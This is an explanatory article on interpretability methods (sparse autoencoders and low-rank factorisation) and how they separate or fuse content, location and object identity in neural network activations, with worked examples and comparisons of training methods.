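# Sparse Dictionaries and Factorised Representations: Separating Content from Location and Identity in Neural Networks

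## Content, location and identity in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, then transforms those lists in steps to produce an output. The lists carry information about what the input contains, where each thing is and which things belong together, but nothing labels which numbers carry which information. Sparse dictionary learning and low-rank factorisation are two families of methods for breaking the lists into simpler parts that a person can inspect one at a time. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

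### Activations and features

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, which are tokens (words or fragments of words) in text and small square patches in images. At every layer it produces one vector of numbers for each piece, called the piece's activation at that layer.

Each layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer $\ell$ as

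$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector the piece starts with, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what layer $k$ adds from other positions through attention, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what that layer computes separately at each position. The running sum is called the residual stream. A vector that marks a patch's position at the input can therefore persist through many layers, alongside what later layers compute about the patch.

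The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a step in which transformers rescale activations. For a fixed input, the rescaling is close to multiplication by a single number, so the survey omits it. But that number depends on the whole activation, so the step mixes position with content in a non-linear way. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) had to approximate this step in the first layer of a language model to separate position from content, though the resulting attention patterns stayed close to the true ones.

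A feature is a property of the input that researchers claim the network represents, such as fur or French text. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues are more guarded and treat this as a hypothesis, the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

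$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the current input. There is decent evidence that some features work this way. Simple linear classifiers can detect them, and adding a feature's direction to an activation can shift the network's behaviour as expected. It is doubtful that all features work this way. The survey's counterexamples include *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024).

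Even where features are directions, the directions need not line up with single neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. Suppose that fur and stripes have unit-length directions separated by an angle $\theta$. Projecting the activation onto the fur direction then gives $\alpha_{\text{fur}} + \alpha_{\text{stripes}}\cos\theta$, and the second term is interference. It is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular and zero when the picture contains no stripes, so a network can function with a great deal of overlap as long as few features occur at once. Superposition remains unproven in large language models, and Barez and colleagues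 note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### What, where and which one

In a picture with a dog in the upper left, the patch covering the dog's ear has a content, a location and an identity. Its content is what it shows (fur, an ear, a dog). Its location is its place in the grid of patches. Its identity is the particular object it belongs to, this dog. With only one dog in the picture, content and identity are hard to tell apart, because "dog" and "this dog" pick out the same patches. If there is a second dog of the same breed in the lower right, the two ear patches match in content but differ in location and identity.

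The same distinctions apply to the text "Ann lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome". If the comma counts as a token, "Paris" is the fourth token and "Rome" the ninth. The content of the fourth token is the city of Paris, its location is fourth place, and its identity is that it goes with Ann. The sentence "Bob lives in Rome, Ann lives in Paris" moves Paris to ninth place and leaves it with Ann. "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Paris" also moves it to ninth place, but gives it to Bob. The network's representation of which properties belong to the same object is called binding, and it distinguishes the last two sentences, which contain exactly the same words.

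Content, location and identity are often correlated in real data. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so location is good evidence of identity. Content is also good evidence of identity when the image contains only one object of each kind. A method can therefore appear to have found one of the three when it has found another.

### Adding and multiplying

The simplest way for a network to combine content with location is addition. The activation for content $c$ at place $p$ is then a content vector plus a location vector:

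$$h(c,p) = v_c + u_p$$

Many image transformers add a learned position vector to each patch at the input, so their activations start out as a sum of content and position. Such a sum is recognisable because the animal cancels out in subtraction, so the difference between "dog, upper left" and "dog, lower right" equals the difference between "cat, upper left" and "cat, lower right". Addition also needs only 1,256 vectors to represent a thousand contents in any of 256 places.

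A multiplicative scheme gives every pairing of content and place its own vector, $w_{c,p}$, so the same thousand contents and 256 places require 256,000 vectors. (Tensor products, which multiply a content vector by a location vector, are a systematic way to build such pairings.) In the extreme case, knowing how the network represents a dog in two places does not help predict how it represents a cat in those places.

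Multiplication records which content goes with which location. Suppose one vector has to represent both a dog in the upper left and a cat in the lower right. Addition gives $v_{\text{dog}} + u_{\text{UL}} + v_{\text{cat}} + u_{\text{LR}}$, which is also the sum for a cat in the upper left and a dog in the lower right. With a vector for each pairing, the sum $w_{\text{dog,UL}} + w_{\text{cat,LR}}$ distinguishes the two arrangements. Transformers avoid part of the problem by keeping a separate activation for each patch or token, but the problem remains wherever a single activation has to summarise several objects.

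Nothing obliges a trained network to stay with one scheme. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each patch activation into an average over all images and positions, a correction for the patch's position, and a remainder that it labels content:

$$h^{(p)}(x) = \mu + \mu_p + r^{(p)}(x)$$

This split is always possible, so it is not evidence that the network itself combines content and location by adding them. If the network had a direction that appeared only for dogs in the upper left, the part of it that varies from image to image would end up in the remainder, and what we label "content" would partly depend on location.

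### Three strengths of separation

The claim that a network or a method "separates" content from location can mean at least three things. The weakest is that simple classifiers can recover both from the activation, one identifying "dog" and another the grid square. A stronger claim is that each has its own parts, so that when a method breaks up the activation, some pieces carry location and others carry content. The strongest is that one can be changed without the other. An experimenter could then move the network's representation of the dog to the lower right without changing what the network later computes about the animal's species.

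The weaker claims don't entail the stronger ones. In a network with a separate vector for every pairing of object and location, a classifier can still recover "dog" by adding up the evidence for "dog, upper left", "dog, upper right" and so on, although no part of the activation represents dogs in general. A method may also find separate parts that later layers don't use.

Each claim needs a different kind of test. Researchers test readout with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to look for identity. The probe takes the activations of two patches, multiplies them together through a learned matrix, and outputs the probability that both patches lie on the same object. On the image model DINOv2-Large, it was right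 90.2% of the time, while always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's score partly reflects location and content. With the related model DINOv3, on objects of 64 patches or more, the average probability the probe gave that two patches of the same object belonged together fell from 0.74 for close neighbours to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling two objects apart when they belonged to the same class. Singal notes that some decay with distance is expected because nearby patches look alike. The class effect is harder to dismiss, since a plain measure of similarity between activations produced only about half of it. The probe therefore does detect some information about identity, but less than its 90.2% score suggests.

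Failed probes also need careful interpretation. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* reports that linear probes recover a patch's coordinates almost perfectly from early-layer activations, but only at chance from the content remainder. Subtracting the average at each position guarantees roughly this result, because the remainder then averages zero at every position and a linear probe has no difference in means to use. A non-linear probe might still succeed. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a more informative failure in a language model whose attention layers pass content through a narrow compressed vector and position through a separate channel. Probing showed that the model had learned to discard position from the compressed vector, although position could easily have leaked in from the activations that feed it, which already contain position.

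The natural test of the claim that content and location have their own parts is ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what changes. If the claim is right, removing the location parts should destroy information about place and spare information about kind, and removing the content parts should do the reverse. Li and colleagues tried something close to this for identity. They assumed that each activation is the sum of a feature part and a binding part, used their probe to estimate the binding part, and shuffled it among the patches of an image. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. The score for labelling regions by class also fell, from 44.1% to 39.2%, although that task doesn't require telling one dog from another. Either class labelling also benefits from knowing which patches belong together, or the estimated binding part contained some content.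 The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

Whether a method finds separate parts also depends on which coordinates it may use. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate subspaces for content and style in image networks, using a selectivity score where 1 is about chance. Sorting individual neurons into two groups gave a score of about 1. Rotating the space first gave moderate separation. Allowing any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, raised the score to 16.1 for style and 5.3 for content. The networks were the same in each case, so a report that two properties are "entangled" means little unless it states which coordinates were allowed.

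The test for independent change is the interchange intervention. An experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of an activation from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the result as the network's output for the base input when the chosen variables are set to the values they take on the source input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to several source inputs at once, each supplying a different part.

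Suppose the base is "Ann lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" and the source is "Ann lives in Oslo, Bob lives in Rome". If the experimenter has correctly located the content of the fourth token, copying it from the source to the base should make the network answer "Oslo" for Ann and still answer "Rome" for Bob. The experimenter writes down the expected answers for many such pairs in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) uses in this form, is the share of pairs on which the network gives the expected answer. The test doesn't require features to be directions, so it applied equally well to the recurrent networks with non-linear storage.

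Feng and Steinhardt (2023) made early use of such swaps in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. Using texts like the Ann and Bob sentence, they proposed that the model adds a "binding ID" vector to each name and each place, and that this vector is the same for every first pair and the same for every second pair, whatever the words. They estimated the difference between the two vectors by averaging over many texts. When they exchanged the binding IDs of the two places but left the places themselves unchanged, accuracy on the original pairing fell from 0.99 and 1.00 for the two people to 0.00 and 0.03. When they also exchanged the IDs of the names, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead of the estimated ones had almost no effect. These results are strong evidence that content and binding IDs can be changed independently,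 at least in short artificial texts with two people.

It is less clear that Feng and Steinhardt changed only identity. They altered the position signals of the names and places and saw little effect, which suggested that the binding IDs were not locations. A year later, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction that encodes the order in which entities appear, and changing the activation along it also swapped who had what. An entity's place in that order is a kind of location, though it differs from token position.

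### From image patches to language models

Barez and colleagues trace the idea behind sparse dictionaries to neuroscientists who suspected that the brain represents a scene with a few active signals out of many. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sums of a few basic patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. A signal $h$ is approximately $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's atoms and most entries of $z$ are zero. Conventional methods search for the best $z$ anew for each signal, which is too slow for a modern language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a small network trained to predict $z$ directly, under an objective that balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and it takes experiments to find out whether a latent matches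 a feature. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that researchers in the early 2010s applied SAEs to raw images, where they learned latents for edges. From 2023 researchers trained SAEs on the activations of language models and found latents for features such as Arabic text, and they have since extended the method to vision and biological models.

Low-rank factorisation expresses a large table of activations or weights as a product of much smaller ones, called factors, on the assumption that a few underlying patterns account for most of the table. An SAE instead allows for many patterns, usually more than the activation has dimensions, on the assumption that only a few are present at a time.

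Neither recipe, in its basic form, refers to location or identity. A single atom for "dog in the upper left" can reconstruct activations as well as separate atoms for "dog" and "upper left". Which strength of separation a given method achieves on a given network is therefore an empirical question. Whether an outside examiner could check the answer, as an audit would require, is a further question.

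## How a sparse dictionary is learned, and when it fuses content with location

Under some conditions, a joint atom for "dog in the upper left" scores better on a sparse autoencoder's training objective than separate atoms for "dog" and "upper left".

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first choose a layer, run the network on a large collection of text or images, and record the layer's activation at every token or patch. An early paper on language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), used activations from Pythia-70M, a small model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Dictionaries have since grown much larger. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, about 28 times the dimension of the activations, on 500 million tokens of text.

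For each activation $h$, an encoder computes a score for every latent and passes the scores through a function $\sigma$ that sets most of them to zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction, and a latent scores highly when the activation points along its direction. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the atoms $d_i$ of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value:

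$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum in the second term is the L1 norm of the code, which grows with the number of active latents and with their values. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. An SAE could lower the L1 term without becoming sparser by lengthening its atoms and shrinking the latents' values in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every atom at one.

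The L1 penalty also pulls the values of active latents towards zero, so the code understates features that are present. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest scores for each activation, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that switching from ReLU to TopK changes what an active latent means. Whether a latent is active depends only on its own score under ReLU, but also on the other latents' scores under TopK. A latent for "top row" could therefore be inactive on a top-row patch because $k$ other latents scored higher there.

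A fixed $k$ also gives a plain patch of sky as many latents as a crowded street. BatchTopK relaxes this constraint by keeping the largest scores across a batch of activations, so only the average number of active latents is fixed. After training, a single threshold replaces the comparison within the batch. JumpReLU SAEs instead learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero.

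Matryoshka SAEs change what the latents have to reconstruct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and choose a series of increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at every size:

$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \Big\| h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\|^2$$

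The first $m_1$ latents are trained to reconstruct the input as well as they can on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes the early latents towards general features and leaves specific features to the later ones.

In all of these designs, a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the latents match features of the network. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in a two-dimensional activation, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, which leaves the activation $(0.5, 0.2)$. An SAE whose atoms are exactly the three feature directions reconstructs this activation perfectly with latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which understates the second feature and misses the third.

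Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers the features fully when they are independent and so rare that hardly any activation contains more than one. Patches don't meet that condition if content and location are both features, because every patch has both.

### Why one joint atom can cost less than two separate ones

A small calculation shows how sparsity can favour fusion. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any network. Suppose that every activation is exactly

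$$h = c + p$$

where $c$ is one of 10 content vectors and $p$ is one of 14 position vectors, say one for each row of a 14-by-14 grid of patches. Assume that all 24 vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, that all 140 pairings occur, and that every atom has length one.

With separate atoms for content and position, the SAE reconstructs a patch by giving both latents the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A joint atom for the same pair must have length one, so it is $(c+p)/\sqrt{2}$, and its latent takes the value $\sqrt{2}$. This is the diagonal of a square with sides $c$ and $p$, which is shorter than the two sides together, so the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41.

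| | Separate atoms | Joint atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per patch | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost per patch | 2 | 1.41 |
| Atoms in the dictionary | 24 | 140 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the joint code. If the latent for a content-position pair has encoder weights $\sqrt{2}(c+p)$ and bias $-\sqrt{2}$, its score before the ReLU is $\sqrt{2}$ when both match, zero when only one matches, and negative when neither does.

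Jin and colleagues prove a more general version for two perpendicular directions of any strength, including partial fusion, in which one atom takes over some of the other's direction. With two components of strength 1, moving half of one component into the other's atom lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.62. An L1 penalty can therefore draw an SAE towards fusion gradually. Under a TopK constraint, fusion helps only once it is complete and a latent drops out, which frees a place for another feature.

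Joint atoms take up more width than separate ones, but the training objective does not penalise width. An SAE with 65,536 latents has room for 140 joint atoms, although it couldn't hold the 256,000 pairings of a thousand contents with 256 places. A dictionary can also contain both kinds of atom. With 60 atoms, it could hold all 24 separate atoms and joint atoms for 36 of the pairings. If all pairings are equally common, about a quarter of patches would then need one latent instead of two, and the average number of latents per patch would fall from 2 to 1.74. If some pairings are more common than others, giving them the joint atoms would lower the average further.

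The calculation shows which dictionary is optimal, but training may not find it. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained SAEs on image transformers that add a learned position vector to each patch at the input. In their main model, 20 of the 3,840 latents formed something close to a coordinate system. Most of them responded to patches in a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, regardless of what the patches showed. The dictionary had room for a joint row-and-column latent for each of the grid's 196 squares, which would have encoded a patch's position with one active latent instead of two, but the SAE learned rows and columns separately.

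The separation was incomplete. When Mannes and colleagues set the 20 latents to zero, a probe could still identify a patch's exact square from the reconstruction 22.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% from the original activations and 0.5% expected by chance. Other latents must therefore carry some information about position, possibly mixed with content. SAEs trained on language models also learn latents for position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts them among the "dense" latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens.

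It is hard to find a published case of a trained SAE that fuses content with location outright. The well-documented cases of latents that merge or split features come from language models and involve properties such as a word and its first letter.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary has several more specific latents in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. One SAE had separate latents for tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and tokens that begin with uppercase "L". Such a split is fairly harmless, since an examiner can find both latents and combine them.

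The same thing could happen to content and location. As the dictionary grows, it might replace its "dog" latent with latents for "dog in the top row", "dog in the second row" and so on. Each would be easy to describe, but none would represent dogs in general. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that, when researchers doubled a dictionary, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represented anything new.

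Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent appears to track a feature but is inactive in certain cases, because a more specific latent supplies the feature's direction there. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's atom pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's atom, but the latent's value on "short" was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation.

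Ablation showed that the language model relied on this contribution. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues deleted the "starts with S" component from the latent's atom, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption results from the same saving as in the joint-atom calculation. The word "short" always begins with S, so a combined atom lets one latent represent both the word and its first letter. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the general latent did not activate if the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's atom became the sum of both directions. Absorption can therefore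 occur even when an SAE has no more latents than there are features. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, and among the Gemma Scope SAEs it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Content and location don't form a hierarchy of this kind, because a dog can be in any row and a row can contain anything. Bussmann and colleagues use the term "feature composition" for the fusion of independent features, such as a single latent for "red triangle". A mixed dictionary would still produce holes like the one at "short". If "dog in row 3" has its own latent, the latent for row 3 can fail to activate on dogs. Every patch that did activate the row-3 latent would lie in row 3, so someone who checked only those patches might conclude that the latent represented the row. But removing it would not remove the network's information about dogs in row 3.

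### Features that occur together

How much accuracy or sparsity must an SAE give up to have atoms that each match a single concept? Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, published in May 2026, treat this as a problem of data compression. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error. Polysemanticity measures how far the atoms mix concepts. For $m$ atoms $d_i$ and true concept directions $v_\ell$, it is

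$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

It is zero when every atom aligns with one concept. The joint atom $(c+p)/\sqrt{2}$ has a squared cosine of one half with both $c$ and $p$, so a dictionary of such atoms scores 0.5.

Their most general result is that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best distortion at a given rate. This is true of any data, because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The result is weak by itself, since a stricter limit might not make either one worse.

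To work out the size of the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that the true concept directions are perpendicular, that the SAE has no biases, and that each row of the encoder and decoder is a plain sum of concept directions. For SAEs with no polysemanticity, they also assume that encoder and decoder share their weights, which they show loses nothing. Under these assumptions, every SAE with no polysemanticity obeys

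$$\text{rate} + \text{distortion} = \text{average number of concepts per input}$$

Each patch in the 140-pair illustration contains two concepts. Separate atoms can therefore reach zero distortion with two active latents, or a distortion of 1 with one active latent. Joint atoms reach zero distortion with only one active latent.

Which concepts an SAE fuses depends on how often they occur together. Take three concepts, A, B and C, and a dictionary with room for only two atoms, both of which may be active at once. One option is an atom for B and an atom for C. Replacing the atom for B with a joint atom for A and B lowers the error exactly when

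$$p_{AB} + p_{ABC} > p_B + p_{BC}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that precisely the listed concepts are present. In words, the joint atom is better when B occurs with A more often than without it.

This condition can hold even when A and B are independent. Suppose each of the three concepts is present in 60% of inputs, independently of the others. Two atoms that each represent one concept leave out the third, which gives an average error of 0.6. A joint atom for A and B plus an atom for C makes an error of 1 only when exactly one of A and B is present. This happens in 48% of inputs, so the average error is lower, at 0.48.

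For images, this suggests that a narrow dictionary would fuse content with location mainly where a content has a usual place. If most sky patches lie near the top of the picture, an atom for "sky at the top" can be more useful than an atom for "sky". An atom tied to one row has no such advantage for a content spread evenly over 14 rows, because only one in 14 of its patches lies in that row. However, the worked cases all concern dictionaries with too few atoms for the number of concepts. In the 140-pair illustration, joint atoms give a lower loss even if every pairing is equally common, because the dictionary has room for all of them.

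Synthetic experiments fit the theory. In one, an SAE with three latents began with atoms that nearly matched single concepts. Training rotated them into mixtures of concepts, and the reconstruction error fell below what unmixed atoms could achieve with the same number of active latents. Nobody can run the same check on a real language model, because the true concepts and their frequencies are unknown. Mencattini and colleagues present their theorems as principles for optimal codes, not exact descriptions of trained SAEs.

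They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data. For location, one could shift the images so that each kind of content appears equally often in every place. That should make a "sky at the top" atom less useful in a narrow dictionary, but joint atoms would still be more efficient in a wide one.

### Remedies and their costs

Matryoshka SAEs can discourage fusion by limiting the room for joint atoms. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary in the illustration has 24 latents. It can't hold 140 joint atoms, so separate atoms give it the lowest error. Those latents also have to stay active when later ones are available, because all the nested reconstructions use the same code. If a later latent for "dog in row 3" replaced "dog" and "row 3", the 24-latent reconstruction would have no active latents for that patch.

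The protection depends on the size of the smallest dictionary. In the Matryoshka SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained for comparison, the smallest dictionary had 2,048 latents, which would be enough for all 140 joint atoms.

Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial features arranged in a hierarchy. The general latents of an ordinary SAE stopped activating when more specific features were present, while those of a Matryoshka SAE stayed active. However, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was somewhat less accurate, and it took modestly longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

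C2R, short for cross-sample consistency regularisation, is a penalty that Jin and colleagues introduced in June 2026. The usual sparsity rules look at one activation at a time, so they don't register whether an SAE uses the same latent for the same feature across different inputs. C2R looks at a whole batch. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j(i)$ whose atom is most similar, and adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

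Here $n$ is the number of latents, $Z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s values across the batch, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is Euclidean length, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two atoms, or zero if the cosine is negative.

Because the penalty uses Euclidean length, it increases when a feature is divided between latents. If a feature is present at strength 1 in 100 inputs and one latent represents it, the length is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents each represent it in 50 of the inputs, the lengths add up to $2\sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1. An L1 penalty would be 100 in either case. The factor $\rho_i^2$ limits the penalty to latents with similar atoms. Without it, C2R would also push unrelated features together.

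In the illustration, two joint atoms that share a content or a row have a cosine of one half, so C2R would penalise them but not the separate atoms, which are perpendicular. Whether this outweighs the benefit of fusion would depend on the strength of the penalty. Jin and colleagues did not test C2R on content and location.

They compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, training each SAE five times with an average of 100 active latents per token. In the table below, absorption is the rate at which a first-letter latent fails to activate because a more specific latent activates instead. Atom similarity is the average cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour. Output fidelity measures how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, where 1 is perfect.

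| Method | Absorption (lower is better) | Atom similarity (lower is better) | Output fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka training reduced absorption the most, but it also lowered fidelity by a small but measurable amount. C2R removed about two thirds of the absorption with no loss of fidelity. For feature splitting, the confidence intervals of the three methods overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them is better.

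C2R's result need not contradict the tradeoff that Mencattini and colleagues describe, because their theorem concerns the best possible SAEs. A trained SAE can fall short of the best, so a better objective may reduce absorption without the tradeoff. The room for such improvement was limited. When Jin and colleagues doubled the penalty's strength, absorption fell to 0.043 but fidelity dropped to 0.952, below the Matryoshka score. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, C2R at its normal strength had the lowest absorption of the methods tested, with slightly lower fidelity than plain BatchTopK.

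Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty discourages splitting and absorption only when the strengths of the two features meet a condition, which held in 88.1% of the absorption cases they checked. They also warn that C2R may suppress features that are distinct but have moderately similar atoms. For example, if the network gives neighbouring rows of an image similar position vectors, C2R might merge those rows into one broader band.

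## How low-rank factorisation splits what from where

A sparse autoencoder decomposes each activation separately. Low-rank factorisation can instead decompose all the activations of an image together, as a table with one row per patch. A patch's location is then its row number, so the factorisation can put location and content into different factors.

Let $Z$ be this table, with $n$ rows for the patches and $d$ columns for the channels (the coordinates of the activation vectors). The factorisation is

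$$Z = LS$$

Each of the $r$ rows of $S$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that represents one concept, such as dog or grass. Entry $L_{ij}$ is the amount of concept $j$ in patch $i$. $S$ therefore describes what is in the picture, and $L$ describes where it is. The factorisation is low-rank because $r$ is much smaller than $n$ and $d$.

### Moving an object by one patch

Take a strip of four patches with three channels. A dog covers the first patch and half of the second, and the rest is grass. If the vector for dog is $(2,0,1)$ and the vector for grass is $(0,2,1)$, the factorisation is

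$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\1&1&1\\0&2&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Z}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{L}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}}_{S}$$

Now the dog moves one patch along the strip:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&1\\2&0&1\\1&1&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Three of the four rows of $Z$ change, as do the same three rows of $L$, but $S$ stays the same. Replacing the dog with a cat would change one row of $S$ and leave $L$ unchanged.

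The factorisation separates content from location this cleanly only because a dog patch has the same activation wherever it is. In a transformer that adds position vectors to its patches, the activations are closer to $Z = LS + U$, where row $i$ of $U$ is the vector for position $i$. A factorisation with only two concepts would leave much of $U$ in the reconstruction error, while in one with more concepts, some rows of $S$ might represent positions instead of contents. Subtracting the average activation at each position before factorising, as *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* does, would remove $U$.

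The factors don't separate identity either. If a second dog appeared in the fourth patch, the dog column of $L$ would have nonzero entries in both places, and nothing would mark them as belonging to two different animals.

### What each method constrains

Many different pairs of $L$ and $S$ have the same product, so every method adds constraints that narrow the choice.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the smallest possible squared error for a given $r$. The rows of $S$ must be perpendicular to each other, as must the columns of $L$, but both matrices can contain negative numbers. On the first strip above, the two channel patterns are about $(0.31, 0.78, 0.54)$ and $(0.86, -0.47, 0.19)$. A grass patch is 2.11 times the first pattern minus 0.75 times the second, and a dog patch is 1.16 times the first plus 1.91 times the second. The reconstruction is perfect, but neither pattern is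 "dog" or "grass". Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD after subtracting the average activation. Here it would find a single axis with dog at one end and grass at the other.

SVD passes the shift test because moving the dog only reorders the rows of $Z$, which doesn't affect the channel patterns. So SVD can separate location from content in this example, but it expresses the content in patterns that are hard to interpret individually.

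Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in $L$ and $S$. Patterns can then add but not cancel, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The dog and grass factors above meet this constraint. NMF suits activations that are never negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU. No efficient algorithm for the exact solution is known, so software usually alternates between solving for $L$ with $S$ fixed and solving for $S$ with $L$ fixed. Each step is easy, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

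Semi-non-negative factorisation (semi-NMF) requires only one factor to be non-negative. If that factor is $L$, a concept can lower a channel as well as raise it, but no patch can contain a negative amount of the concept. This suits transformers, whose activations usually include negative values.

| Method | Amounts, $L$ | Concept vectors, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| SVD | Perpendicular columns, any sign | Perpendicular rows, any sign |
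| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | No negative entries | Any sign |

### Editing generated images

By 2000, Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman were separating style from content with bilinear models, which multiply style factors by content factors. Two decades later, other researchers applied related methods inside image generators, where editing the factors visibly changes the image.

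The generators were part of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator turns a short vector of random numbers into an image, layer by layer. Each intermediate layer has a grid of positions, with a vector of channels at each one.

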